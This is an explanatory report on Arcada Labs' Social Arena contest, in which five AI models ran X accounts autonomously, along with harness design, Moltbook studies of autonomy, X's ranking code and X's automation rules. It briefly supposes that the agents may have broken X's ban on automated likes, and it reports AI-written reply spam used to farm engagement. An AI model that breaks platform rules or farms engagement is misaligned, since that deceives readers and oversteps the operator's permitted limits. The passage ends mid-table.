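# Social Arena: Arcada Labs' test of AI models as autonomous social media agents on X

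## What Social Arena is and who built it

Social Arena is a public contest in which five AI models each ran an account on X (formerly Twitter), with no human writing the posts. Arcada Labs, a San Francisco startup that builds tests of AI models, started it on January 15, 2026. The Decoder covered it in February in *A new benchmark pits five AI models against each other*. At that point, no account had more than 76 followers.

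According to The Decoder, Social Arena measures whether an AI model can build a following, draw engagement (likes, replies and shares) and keep up a consistent persona, with a recognisable voice and set of interests. These reflect a broader ability to move through social settings "in a culturally fluent way". Most other tests of AI models measure knowledge or logic.

The contestants were GPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast, GLM 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro. All five came out in November or December 2025, so they were recent when the contest began. By April 8, 2026, a public ranking included a newer model from each of the five makers, according to the bank MUFG's digest, *AI Weekly 4 10 Updated Rankings on Global AI Language Models* (2026).

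| Model in Social Arena | Maker | Newer model in the April 2026 ranking (MUFG) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | xAI | Grok 4.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |
| GLM 4.7 | Zhipu AI (also Z.ai), of Beijing | GLM 5.1 |
| GPT 5.2 | OpenAI | GPT 5.4 |

What the five accounts did is evidence about models of early 2026, and newer models may behave quite differently. xAI, which makes Grok, bought X in March 2025, so the Grok account competed on a network owned by its maker. Nothing on record suggests that X favoured that account, though it remains possible.

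### Models, agents and live tests

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write and hold a conversation. By itself it only produces text, and it has no clock, no login and no memory beyond the text it is given. To run an account, it needs surrounding software, called a harness, that supplies standing instructions (the system prompt), tools such as a search engine or a way to post, some form of memory, and a schedule. A model that has tools and repeatedly decides for itself what to do next is an agent. In Social Arena, each agent did one round of work an hour and, at the end of it, chose whether to post, reply, like or share.

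An agent's score reflects both the model and the harness it runs in, and the same model can do well in one harness and badly in another. Arcada Labs gave all five agents the same system prompt, which The Decoder presents as a matter of fairness. The shared prompt makes it more plausible that differences between the accounts come from the models, but doesn't prove that they do, because a prompt may suit some models better than others.

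A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models, usually a fixed set of questions with known answers. This kind of test is cheap to run and anyone can repeat it, but it becomes less useful over time. Once the best models answer nearly every question correctly, the test can no longer distinguish between them. The questions also tend to end up in later models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill.

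Some evaluators respond by writing harder questions and keeping them unpublished. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes one such change, made when three of Social Arena's contestants were among the leading models. One of the harder tests, CritPt, has 71 unpublished doctoral-level physics problems. GPT-5.2 came first with 11.6 percent, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro with 9.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.5 with 4.6 percent.

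Others have moved to live benchmarks, which score models by what happens in a real setting. Researchers at the University of Chicago built one called Prophet Arena, in which models forecast events whose outcomes aren't yet known. Xu, a member of the team, said in the University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI*, "You can't memorize tomorrow's news, because it hasn't happened yet." Likewise, no model could have learned in advance how readers on X would react to a post in late January 2026.

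Agents give evaluators another reason to move beyond fixed questions, because the work people give them is long and seldom has a single right answer. Arena, a company best known for its public ranking of language models by users' votes, also compares agents on tasks that its users bring. In its sessions, 53.2% of the work was coding or repairing code and 39.0% was making other kinds of files. About a third of recent sessions ended with at least 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of input in the final turn, roughly the length of a book. An answer key would be hard to write for such sessions, and harder still for a month of posting on X.

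Nobody can rerun a live test under the same conditions, which is its drawback. A sceptic could repeat a fixed test the next day, but to check a result from Social Arena they would have to start new accounts, at another time and in front of other readers.

### The company

Arcada Labs' founders, Grace Li and Kamryn Ohly, were computer science students at Harvard when they built a game engine at a hackathon, according to *Proving AI in the Real World*, an August 3, 2026 statement by Index Ventures, the company's lead investor. The AI models in the engine produced code that worked but graphics that looked wrong, so Li and Ohly built a small comparison game for themselves in which they typed a request, looked at what several models made, and picked the best result. That game became Design Arena, the company's first product, which ranks models based on such votes.

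An early post about it, *Show HN* (2025), appeared on the programmers' forum Hacker News on July 12 and described a ranking game made with friends. By then the company was part of the summer 2025 batch of Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches early-stage startups. The formal launch followed on August 12. In *Launch HN*, Li, posting as grace77, reported that the site had grown within a month from about 25 language models to 54, along with image, video and audio models and 22 tools for building software. She also wrote that the company planned to earn money by testing successive versions of a product for companies that want to know whether the new one is better.

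Sources differ slightly on who founded the company. Y Combinator's company profile, *Design Arena*, names Li as chief executive and Ohly as chief technology officer, and lists a team of three. The Decoder adds Jayden Personnat as head of AI, and says all three run the startup and previously worked at Apple and Nvidia. Index Ventures names only Li and Ohly as co-founders.

The business plan worked quickly. *Design Arena*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, says the company first approached large customers in September 2025 and signed its first major contract with an AI developer shortly afterwards. Index Ventures reports that annual recurring revenue (current income from continuing contracts, scaled up to a year) then rose from $5 million to $60 million in six months, while the company was profitable and had a team of ten. Sacra also estimates $60 million for July 2026.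 If the six months ended around then, annual recurring revenue was still near $5 million when Social Arena started.

Arcada Labs' $7.9 million seed round, its first large investment, became public on August 3, 2026. TechCrunch covered it, and WorldPing's *DesignArena creators raise $7.9 million to bring taste to AI models*, a short brief of that report, says Design Arena has 5.3 million users. Users pay nothing, and the money comes from AI developers, who according to Sacra buy private evaluations, user preference data, launch-day tests, and analyses of where a model falls short. Other evaluators sell similar services. Arena, the larger rival, reached $100 million in annualised revenue from its paid evaluation service by June 2026, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*.

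Some of these customers had models in Social Arena. According to Index Ventures, Google used Design Arena to test Gemini 3 before its launch, and OpenAI and xAI have also used it to evaluate their models. These companies made three of the five contestants. Google must have started using Design Arena before the contest, since Gemini 3 Pro was already out when the contest began. Index does not name Anthropic or Zhipu AI, which made the other two contestants, as users, but they may also have been paying customers.

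Sacra considers it a business risk that Arcada Labs ranks its own largest customers, because the company has to persuade everyone else that the contracts do not affect the rankings. This concern applies only partly to Social Arena, since X counts the views, likes and followers, and Arcada Labs has no obvious way to manipulate them. But Arcada Labs did choose the contestants, write the instructions and decide what to display. There is no evidence that it used any of these choices to help a customer, or that anyone paid for a place.

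Design Arena remains Arcada Labs' main product, but the company has built several other contests. Its site lists AudioArena, for sound, and the company also runs Prediction Arena, where models trade on prediction markets.

### What the company says it is doing

Arcada Labs describes itself on its website as "distilling the human experience". The company says that traits such as aesthetic judgment, personality and play shape what people value and are hard to measure, so it designs settings that reveal them. The site groups its contests into design, sound and play, with play still marked as coming soon. The company used similar language as early as its Y Combinator launch text, which calls Design Arena a first step towards understanding the human experience.

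Arcada Labs has also described its work as engineering "evolutionary pressure" for AI to become autonomous. This is rather different from the first description, in which it compares models' work to learn what people like. Here it is studying the models themselves, and people or markets are the environment in which they have to function.

The likes on a Social Arena post can be read as evidence about human taste, or as a reward that pushes an agent towards whatever earns more likes. *Prediction Arena* (2026), the company's paper on its trading contest, uses similar language, with "natural selection pressure" referring to the way models that predict well make money and the rest lose it. Evolution also requires something to copy the winners, with variation, into a next generation. An agent in Social Arena could change its strategy after seeing its own figures, but that is closer to learning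 from experience. Selection in the stricter sense would begin only if developers trained new models on the results or chose between models because of them, and there is no public evidence that anyone has done so with Social Arena.

The company seems to be moving in that direction in its main business. When a Hacker News reader asked in August 2025 whether it was training a model to stand in for the human voters, grace77 replied that it was not training models at all. A year later it was hiring engineers to do roughly what the reader had described. Intelligence (2026), a job advertisement under the name the company had adopted by August, is for people to train models of human preference and turn users' choices into signals for training AI. It also states a new mission, to "give every human superintelligence, and make superintelligence more human".

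Index Ventures justifies all the contests with one argument, that models are weak wherever they get no feedback from the real world. It says they struggle with growing an audience, trading and product design, among other things. "The constraint isn't intelligence or raw capability", the firm writes; models lack a place where success and failure are plain to see. Index is defending its own investment, and Social Arena gives its argument little support so far. The agents got real-world feedback every hour and still had almost no followers when The Decoder looked. That may be because a few weeks is a short time and new accounts struggle whoever runs them.

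### What is on public record

The direct evidence about Social Arena is limited to The Decoder's article, the project's own website and the five agents' posts. The article summarizes the website, which it credits as its source. It reproduces a diagram of the agents' hourly routine, some sample posts and a chart of views, but it contains no interview with the founders and refers readers to the site for details of the method. Web searches in December 2026 found neither the site nor the five accounts. Prediction Arena has a paper describing its design, but no such paper is on record for Social Arena, and the full text of Social Arena's system prompt is not available.

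Intelligence itself has added only one sentence since then. In August 2026, the company wrote that Social Arena "tested" whether models can grow and engage audiences on X as independent agents. The February description also mentioned persona and cultural fluency, which this one omits. The past tense suggests that the contest is over, but no announcement of its end and no final standings have been found. The latest known figures are those The Decoder published in February.

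## How the agents run without human help

### One hourly cycle

In Social Arena, the harness starts a new cycle every hour. According to The Decoder, the agent checks current trends, reviews its own performance figures and researches material to write about, then decides whether to post, reply, like or share. The engagement figures update after the cycle, and the agent can use the new numbers an hour later.

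At each step, the model writes a request in a set format, such as a search query. The harness runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, which is all the text the model has to work from at that point. The model may then request another search or write a post, which the harness sends to X.

Arcada Labs documented a similar arrangement in *Prediction Arena* for its trading contest, which used the same five models plus a newer Grok and began three days before Social Arena. The harness collected market prices and each agent's account status, passed them to the model, checked the trades it returned, carried them out and recalculated the scores. The models could search the web, keep notes and trade, and the harness rejected requests for any other tool. Social Arena probably works similarly, but no published document confirms it.

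It is unclear whether an agent can take more than one action per cycle, or whether it can take none. It is also unclear whether the agent receives the text of replies to its posts or only a count of them. With only a count, it could hardly hold a conversation.

In an invented example, the harness starts a round at 2 pm for an agent whose account has twelve followers. The trends include a storm over northern Europe and a new phone. The account's figures show that a remark about the phone got 9 views that morning, while a post on how storms get their names got 60 views and two likes. The agent searches for more about storm names, finds that weather services retire the names of the most destructive storms, and posts a sentence about it. If the harness lets it keep notes, it also records that explanations of weather terms do better than remarks about products.

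At 3 pm the harness sends the model a new context with the same system prompt, the note, the current trends and the updated figures. The storm post now has 140 views and one reply, from a reader asking who decides which names to retire. The agent looks this up and replies instead of posting again. Within an hour it has switched from commenting on trends to explaining the weather. That may be a mistake, since the time of day could easily explain the gap between 9 and 60 views.

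### Feedback without training

The model stays the same from one cycle to the next, such as from 2 pm to 3 pm in the example, and only its context changes. Its output depends on that context and on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The probability that the agent takes action *a* in cycle *t* is P(*a* | *c*ₜ, *θ*), where *c*ₜ is the context in that cycle and *θ* stands for the weights.

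A developer who trained a model on the same feedback to earn likes would change *θ*, and with it the model's behaviour for everyone who used the new version. An agent that adjusts through its context changes only what its own account does. If someone deleted its notes and figures, the next cycle would start where the first one did in January.

The agent needs memory, and the harness has to supply it. OpenClaw, an open-source harness that many people used in 2026, keeps it in ordinary text files. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes one file that holds the agent's character, another that starts the agent on a schedule, and a third that holds a compressed version of its history. The agent often compresses its own history to save context for other work. In Prediction Arena, the agents could store, search and edit notes within a size limit.

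The Decoder mentions performance data in Social Arena but no notes. An agent that received only performance data could identify which posts did well, but would have no record of what each was meant to do. It could still keep up a persona if its old posts were in the context, or if the model tended to write the same way every time.

It is unclear how much memory changes an agent's social behaviour. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents for a week on Moltbook, a forum like Reddit where AI agents post and people watch. Of the two agents that had to check every action before taking it, the one without memory took part in 11 of the forum's communities and the one with memory in 4. Wilson and colleagues suggest that memory makes an agent stick to familiar places. But of the two agents that could act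 freely, the one with memory took part in more communities, 8 compared with 5. Each condition had only one agent, so chance may explain both results.

An hourly update gives an agent a chance to learn, but feedback in context doesn't guarantee improvement. In Prediction Arena, models trading on the exchange Kalshi received a summary each cycle of losing patterns to avoid and winning patterns to repeat. All six lost money in the first 34 days and lost more in the next 23. No agent traded without the summary, so the losses might have been worse without it.

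### What autonomy means in this contest

Whether an agent runs without human help depends on who sets its goal, who writes its text, who decides when it acts, and who can intervene. An agent may be independent in some of these ways but not others.

| Question | The model's part in Social Arena | The part people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | Chooses topics and style | Arcada Labs wrote the system prompt and chose what to measure |
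| Who writes the text? | Writes the posts and replies | None, by the company's account |
| Who decides when to act? | Chooses an action within each cycle | Arcada Labs set the hourly schedule |
| Who can intervene? | No documented part | Arcada Labs can change or stop the harness, and X can restrict an account under its rules for automation |

Arcada Labs says it does not tell the agents to chase viral content, and that they have to develop their own taste and choose their own topics. This gives them a good deal of freedom, but the view and like counts they receive every hour are a strong hint about what counts as success, even if the prompt never mentions it.

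In the AI Village, a project in which several AI agents pursue goals in public, the organisers usually send the agents a goal in the group chat and put a reminder in the system prompt, according to AI Digest's *How the AI Village works*. Sometimes they let the agents pick their own goals for a week. Social Arena falls somewhere between these two approaches, since the contest is fixed but the agents choose their own subjects.

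Harnesses also differ in how much they let the model decide within a round. Wilson and colleagues gave all their agents the same seven-step routine, scheduled every 20 minutes. The agent had to check its notifications, read the 25 newest posts, find three of interest, comment, upvote what it liked, follow authors it had upvoted several times, and record the visit. Only writing a new post was optional. A Social Arena agent seems to have more choice, since it can decide at the end of its cycle between posting, replying, liking and sharing.

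Whoever runs the harness can always stop it. In Prediction Arena, Arcada Labs monitored the agents but let no one override individual trades. It may have followed the same rule in Social Arena, but it has not said so publicly, and no outsider has checked whether anyone edited or blocked posts. Experiments like this normally need some human work. Wilson and colleagues had to restart sessions by hand when a server ran short of resources or the forum's activity limits cut them off, but this did not make their agents less autonomous in what they wrote.

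An agent in Social Arena can reasonably be called autonomous if people set the contest, the instructions and the schedule, but the model writes all the text and chooses every action, and nobody approves, edits or overrides its choices. The available description fits this definition, but it relies on Arcada Labs' own claims.

### One prompt and five "personalities"

The five agents share a system prompt, but The Decoder also reports that each runs with a different "personality" (its quotation marks). The word could mean more than one thing here, and whether the comparison is fair depends on which meaning is right.

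Arcada Labs may have assigned the personalities. A harness can combine a shared prompt with separate text for each agent, as OpenClaw does when it adds a character file to the system prompt at the start of a session. "The same system prompt" would then refer only to the shared part. Differences between the Claude and Gemini accounts could come from what Arcada Labs wrote about each character, and the contest would compare pairs of model and character.

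Alternatively, the personalities may have emerged from differences in how the models' makers trained them, in which case all five models would have received identical instructions. This arrangement is fairer, and it fits better with the quotation marks and the company's statement that the agents must develop their own taste. The shared prompt might call for a personality without describing one. The standard OpenClaw character file, for example, includes the instruction to "have opinions" but doesn't specify any.

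A personality could also emerge partly by accident. If an agent's first post on a subject happens to do well, the figures in its context will make that subject look successful, and after a few days its history will be full of posts about it. Two accounts with the same model and prompt could develop different personalities this way. Social Arena had one account per model, so its results can't be used to distinguish a lasting trait of the model from the effect of an early accident.

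There is good evidence that models behave differently under the same instructions. Four of Wilson and colleagues' agents had the same character file and routine but different models. The Claude Opus 4.7 agent averaged 216 words per post or comment, and the GPT 5.4 agent averaged 96. The GPT agent asked no questions and stayed in one community, while the Qwen 3.6 Plus agent took part in six. In Prediction Arena, where all the models also got the same prompt, Claude Opus 4.5 made 886 trades on Kalshi and Grok 4.1 Fast made 129.

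However, assigned characters can have a far larger effect. When Wilson and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the character file, average length ranged from 9 words to 261. Their characters were very different, and one had instructions to speak rarely, so a more similar set would probably have produced a smaller range. But if Arcada Labs wrote a character for each agent, even a short one, the characters could easily outweigh the differences between models that the contest is meant to show.

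The posts alone can't show whether Arcada Labs assigned the agents' personalities or they emerged on their own. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) surveys research which found that agents drift from assigned roles towards the behaviour their training favours, so an assigned character may come to look like a natural one. The full instructions, including any text that only one agent received, would settle the question, but Arcada Labs' home page contains neither the prompt nor a description of the agents. Based on one news article, it is more likely that the personalities emerged.

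### What Moltbook shows about checking autonomy

The forum Moltbook opened at the end of January 2026, about two weeks after Social Arena began. It shows how badly observers can misjudge who is behind an agent's posts. Agents there seemed to claim consciousness, start a religion about crustaceans and declare hostility to humans, and the posts drew worldwide attention. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) treated Moltbook as an agent-only society with "no human users in the interaction loop".

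People set much of each agent's goal, since its owner wrote, or at least could write, the files that determined its beliefs, tone and posting rules. *When Agents Talk* (2026) likens such an agent more to "a programmable persona" than to an independent actor. The model usually wrote the text, but a security flaw let people post directly as any agent. The harness started the agent on a schedule, usually every four hours or more, but the owner could also tell it to post, or rewrite its files, at any time.

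Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate autonomous agents from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts. The idea is that an agent on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in now and then will make the intervals less even. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. This coefficient of variation is 0 for perfectly even gaps and grows as they become more uneven. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced.

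The data covered 226,938 posts and 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The method required at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. It classified 15.3% of these as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six of the forum's famous themes to the first account that posted each. None of those accounts was clearly autonomous. The first posts about consciousness, the crustacean religion and cryptocurrency came from accounts with irregular timing. The first post hostile to humans came from an account in the middle range, and the accounts that started the other two themes could not be classified.

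One of those two themes, the use of phrases such as "my human" for an agent's owner, appeared in 17.2% of posts before the forum shut down for a security breach. Li found the phrase in an instruction file that Moltbook supplied to the agents, as part of a suggested topic. Anyone who had seen only the posts would have mistaken it for a custom that the agents had developed among themselves. Social Arena's prompt is unpublished, and if it contains examples, readers could make the same mistake about its agents' favourite subjects.

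Li's percentages are much less certain than the general finding that people were heavily involved. In a version dated February 7, five days earlier, Li put 26.5% of classified agents in the autonomous group and 36.8% in the human-influenced group. That version used fewer posts overall, accepted accounts with as few as three posts, and included the timing of comments. It also reported that irregular accounts more often had throwaway owners and suspicious content, which supported the method. Neither link appeared in the later version.

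This left the shutdown as the main evidence. Every agent had to log in again afterwards, and Li reports that 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But the overall figure appears to come from the earlier version of the paper. In the later version it is 54.8%, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that the scheduled agents returned before the human operators, which is the opposite of the order the test depends on. The length of the shutdown is uncertain too, because Li gives it as 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

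A more basic problem, which would affect Social Arena even more, is that an agent that may choose not to post will leave uneven gaps between posts with no human involved. Suppose it runs every hour and posts with probability *p* each time, independently of earlier runs. The coefficient of variation of its gaps is then √(1 − *p*). If it posts in a quarter of its runs, the coefficient is 0.87, well outside the autonomous group. To get below 0.5, it would have to post in more than three quarters of them. An agent that posts in bursts can go higher still. Gaps of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 20 hours, which might follow from an afternoon of posts about a football match, give about 1.6, and Li's method would count the account as human-influenced.

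Regularly spaced posts are good evidence of automation but don't show who wrote the text, since a person can schedule posts in advance. Lewis used 290,251 Moltbook posts and 1.8 million comments with timestamps finer than a second. Rather than sort thousands of accounts into groups, Lewis made the narrower claim that three agents had machine signatures that rule out a human puppeteer.

On X, the minute of the hour at which posts appear would be a better clue to automation than the length of the gaps between them. If the harness starts every cycle at about the same minute, posts should cluster shortly after it, even if the agent skips some hours. Posts that someone sent by hand would tend to appear at other minutes. X displays the time of every post, so anyone who found the five accounts could run this check. It would not detect a person who edited the text before the harness sent it.

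## What views, likes and followers on X measure

Social Arena compares its five agents by figures that X produces for every account. The largest is usually the view count. X's *About view counts* defines a view as any display of a post to a logged-in user, whether in a feed, in search results or on a profile. Someone who sees the same post on a phone and then on a computer adds two views, and authors add views by looking at their own posts. X's developer documentation calls a view an impression and defines it as one appearance of a post on a user's screen, so under either definition a post can be counted without being read.

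These details can matter a lot for an account whose posts get a few dozen views, though they hardly matter for a well-known one. If three people at Arcada Labs each opened a new post on a phone and a laptop, they would add six views. Viewing a post embedded in another website doesn't add a view, so if Social Arena's site embeds posts, its visitors count only when they click through to X.

| Figure | What it counts | What it can show | What it leaves open |
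|---|---|---|---|
| View | One display of a post, repeats included | The post reached a screen | Whether anyone read it, and how many different people saw it |
| Like | One tap by one account, which it can take back | Someone noticed the post and reacted, usually favourably | Whether the reader agreed, was amused or was being polite |
| Reply | One post written in answer | Someone thought it worth writing back | Whether the answer is praise, a correction or an insult |
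| Share | A repost, which passes the post on unchanged; X counts quotes, which add a comment, separately | Someone wanted others to see it | Whether they admired it or were mocking it |
| Follower | One account that has chosen to receive another's posts | Someone expected to want more | Whether they still read the posts, or are a person at all |

People also share posts by copying the link or sending it in a private message, and the public figures include neither.

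### Why a reply can collect views without followers

The gap between views and followers is widest when an account replies under a popular post. Readers open the conversation because of the original post, and X counts a view for each reply that appears on their screens as they scroll. For the account to gain followers, some of those readers must notice who wrote the reply, open the profile and decide they want to see more. A reply often makes sense only next to the post it answers, so it gives them little idea of what else the account posts.

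The expected number of new followers is roughly the number of views, times the share of viewers who open the profile, times the share of those who then follow. Suppose an agent's reply to a famous singer gets 4,000 views, one viewer in 200 opens the profile, and one in 20 of those follows, so the agent gains one follower. One of the agent's own posts with 100 views would also gain one follower if one viewer in ten opened the profile and one in ten of those followed, but the reply would look forty times better if the two were compared by views.

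### How X chooses posts for a feed

X has two main feeds. According to X's *For You Home Timeline Recommendations*, the Following feed shows only posts from accounts the reader follows, newest first. The For You feed also includes posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow and ranks everything by a predicted score, so an account with very few followers might find new readers there.

X has published versions of its For You code since 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* dates the release of a rewritten version to January 20, 2026, five days after Social Arena began. That version is the best available guide to how the feed worked during the test, though outsiders can't confirm that it matches the code X was running.

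According to the outline X published with the January code, the system first collects candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the reader follows, and one called Phoenix searches posts from everyone else. Phoenix turns the reader's history of likes, replies and other actions into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose lists have the highest dot product with the reader's. The system then removes duplicates, old posts, posts the reader has already seen, and posts from accounts the reader has blocked or muted.

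For each remaining post, a model based on xAI's Grok-1 estimates how likely this particular reader is to react in each of 15 ways. Some are welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post or following its author. Others are unwelcome, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. The score combines the estimates:

Score = *w*₁*P*₁ + *w*₂*P*₂ + … + *w*₁₅*P*₁₅

Each *P* is the probability of one reaction and each *w* is its weight, which is positive for welcome reactions and negative for unwelcome ones. The system then lowers the scores of further posts by the same author and adjusts those of posts by strangers. It selects the posts with the highest scores and makes a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

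The example below covers one reader and uses invented weights and probabilities for only four of the reactions. It compares a post from the agent, a stranger to this reader, with one from a friend the reader follows.

| Reaction | Invented weight | Agent's post: probability | Weight × probability | Friend's post: probability | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 4% | 0.040 | 3% | 0.030 |
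| Reply | 8 | 0.5% | 0.040 | 0.4% | 0.032 |
| Follow the author | 10 | 0.2% | 0.020 | 0% | 0 |
| Mark "not interested" | −20 | 0.2% | −0.040 | 0.05% | −0.010 |
| Score | | | 0.060 | | 0.052 |

The agent's post scores higher than the friend's until the system adjusts the scores of strangers' posts. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined an older version of the code, from September 2025, which by default multiplied a stranger's score by 0.75. That would lower the agent's post to 0.045, behind the friend's. The older code also multiplied the score of any reply by a separate 0.75, so a stranger's reply kept only 0.5625 of its score. An agent's reply under a celebrity's post is therefore more likely to get its views from people who open the conversation than from the For You feed.

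The formula is also sensitive to negative feedback. If the chance that this reader marks the agent's post "not interested" rose from 0.2% to 0.5%, the post's score would drop to zero.

Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X released its working weights only on August 13, 2026. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an outsider's AI-assisted reading of that code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5 and copying the link 20. Copying the link, which readers and rivals can't see in the public figures, therefore had forty times the weight of a like, the reaction they watch most closely. The weights multiply predicted probabilities rather than past reactions, and rare reactions need larger weights to affect the score at all, so one copied link isn't worth forty likes. X may also have used different weights in January and February.

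### The cold start of a new account

A new account has a cold start problem because it needs an audience to be shown widely, which is also how it would gain an audience. Until it has followers, its posts can't enter anyone's feed through Thunder. Phoenix has to find them among strangers' posts, and they then have to outscore posts from accounts the reader follows. A prediction model also has less data to work with when few people have reacted to an account.

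The September 2025 code also disadvantaged new accounts in other ways. Bekavac and Mayer found that it looked up one measure of how well a post matched a reader's interests only if the post already had at least nine likes. The ranking model also used a reputation score based on who followed an account, and followers with good reputations counted for more. Before scoring posts, the code dropped all those older than 48 hours, so a good post had little time to be discovered. It isn't clear how much of this survived the January rewrite, in which X claimed to have removed nearly all such hand-made rules.

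Posting more often has diminishing returns because X lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author in a reader's feed. In the August code, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes it, an author's first post in the feed keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third 43.75% and the fourth about 34%. These figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where *k* is the number of posts by the same author already ahead of it. If an agent posted every hour, its posts would mostly compete with one another. The January version also reduced the scores of repeated authors, but X's outline doesn't give the amounts.

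X later added some help for newcomers. By August, the system could lift one post per feed to about fifteenth or sixteenth place if its author had fewer than 1,000 followers and the post had fewer than 1,000 views. All five Social Arena accounts had far fewer than 1,000 followers in February and would have qualified, but the outline of the January code mentions no such feature. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by July X had also begun to favour posts between people who follow each other, which helps a new account only after someone has followed it back. If Arcada Labs had started the same contest in September, the accounts might have grown faster even if the agents were no better.

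### Paid badges, links and automation

Users can buy a blue checkmark through X's Premium subscription, and in 2023 it clearly increased reach. Bekavac and Mayer found that the 2023 code multiplied a subscriber's score by 4 for readers who followed the account and by 2 for other readers. In the September 2025 code, those boosts had been removed or no longer ran. The ranking model still received the author's checkmark status, but its effect depended on parts of the system that X has not released. X's January 2026 outline also lists verification status among the author information it collects.

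Outside studies of the feed don't settle whether a paid badge increases exposure. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) found that, on Twitter before it became X, accounts with the older checkmark, which Twitter gave to businesses and officials, got less exposure in the algorithmic feed than either paying or unverified accounts. That is little evidence about the effect of a paid badge in 2026. There is no record of whether Arcada Labs bought subscriptions for the agents. If it bought them for all five, the agents would share any advantage, but their figures would be harder to compare with those of ordinary new accounts.

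Neither X's January outline nor *A Like Is Worth 0.5* mentions a penalty for links, and opening a link is one of the reactions that the August model predicts. Many people who post for a living still believe that X penalises links, and Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, lists link penalties among the things musicians should know about the August code. A post with a link could score lower without a penalty if readers tend to scroll past it. This might put an agent that looks up and cites material at a disadvantage, but there is no direct evidence of it.

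Likewise, no published evidence shows that X lowers a post's score because software sent it, but X does try to detect low-quality material. The September 2025 code could attach labels from Grok to each post, including labels for spam and low quality and a score for "slop" (a common term for careless AI-generated content). The spam filter was off by default in that code, and X has not released definitions of the labels. In May 2026, X (2026) added a component to the published code that classifies posts and detects spam. Such filters could affect an account whose posts all sound alike, whether or not a person writes them.

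A mistaken spam label would hurt a small account most. In the August code, X applied 26 more checks to posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow than to posts from accounts the reader does, so it could hide a post from non-followers and still show it to followers. An account with twelve followers would then have almost no audience left.

### X's rules for automated accounts

As of May 2026, X's developer rules require automated accounts to carry an "Automated" label on their profile, state in their bio that they are bots and who runs them, and link to an account managed by a person. They must use X's official programming interface (API) to read and write posts. Operators who script a web browser instead risk permanent suspension.

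X lets an automated account reply only to someone who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction. AI-written replies also need X's prior approval. X bans all automated likes and treats posting on trending topics to gain visibility as manipulation.

The agents The Decoder describes can choose to like posts, so it is hard to see how they could have followed all of this. X may have given Arcada Labs special permission, or the ban may have come in after the contest began. Arcada Labs may also have broken the rule, or the agents may never have liked a post. Nothing on record shows which explanation is right, and the May wording doesn't prove what applied in January.

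From February 23, 2026, X blocked replies through the API unless the author of the original post had mentioned the account or quoted one of its posts, according to PiunikaWeb's *X API blocks automated spam replies* (2026). X did this because accounts were posting large numbers of AI-written replies under other people's posts to raise their own figures, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). OpenTweet's *Fix* (2026), a help page from a vendor of posting software, describes the limit as still in force at the end of August. The limit covers the pay-per-use access that anyone can buy, but not X's Enterprise contracts.

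The change came on the 39th day after the contest started. The Decoder's article appeared the same month, so nearly all, and perhaps all, of the period it covers fell before the new limit. Arcada Labs has not said publicly what kind of access it had, so it is unclear whether the limit affected the agents. With ordinary access, an agent could no longer have replied to a celebrity who had never mentioned it. It could probably still have answered people who replied to its own posts, because such a reply normally includes the account's name. In that case, views from before and after February 23 would not be comparable, because the agents would have lost the easiest way to get them.

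By August, users with ordinary API access could also no longer like posts, follow accounts or quote posts, according to OpenTweet (2026), and a post cost $0.20 to send with a link and $0.015 without one. It is not known when these changes took effect or whether they affected the agents.

X's rules prohibit developers from training AI models on data from X, except for Grok, whose maker owns the network. The other four makers in the contest would need X's permission to use the results as training data.

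### What an audit with AI-driven readers found

Published code can show how a feed is put together but not what it displays. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues directly measured what feeds displayed, using 1,120 accounts that AI-driven agents operated as readers. The paper came out in June 2026, but they collected the data from November 5 to 28, 2024, starting on the day of the US presidential election.

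The study used 14 personas based on census and survey data, each describing a fictional American's age, home town, education and political outlook. Each persona had 80 accounts, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o with the same instructions. Twenty had profiles that matched the persona, and three other groups of twenty showed a different age, gender or location. Because all four groups behaved the same way, a difference in what X displayed could be attributed to the profile.

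Each account began by choosing whom to follow from X's suggestions. It then browsed for about ten minutes eight times a day, four times in the For You feed and four in the Following feed. For every post, the model chose to like it, follow the author, read the replies or ignore it. The accounts never posted. Together they recorded more than 200,000 displays of posts, and Morosini and colleagues compared how common each type of content was in the two feeds:

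Amplification = (share in For You ÷ share in Following − 1) × 100%

| Type of content | Share in the Following feed | Amplification in For You |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% |
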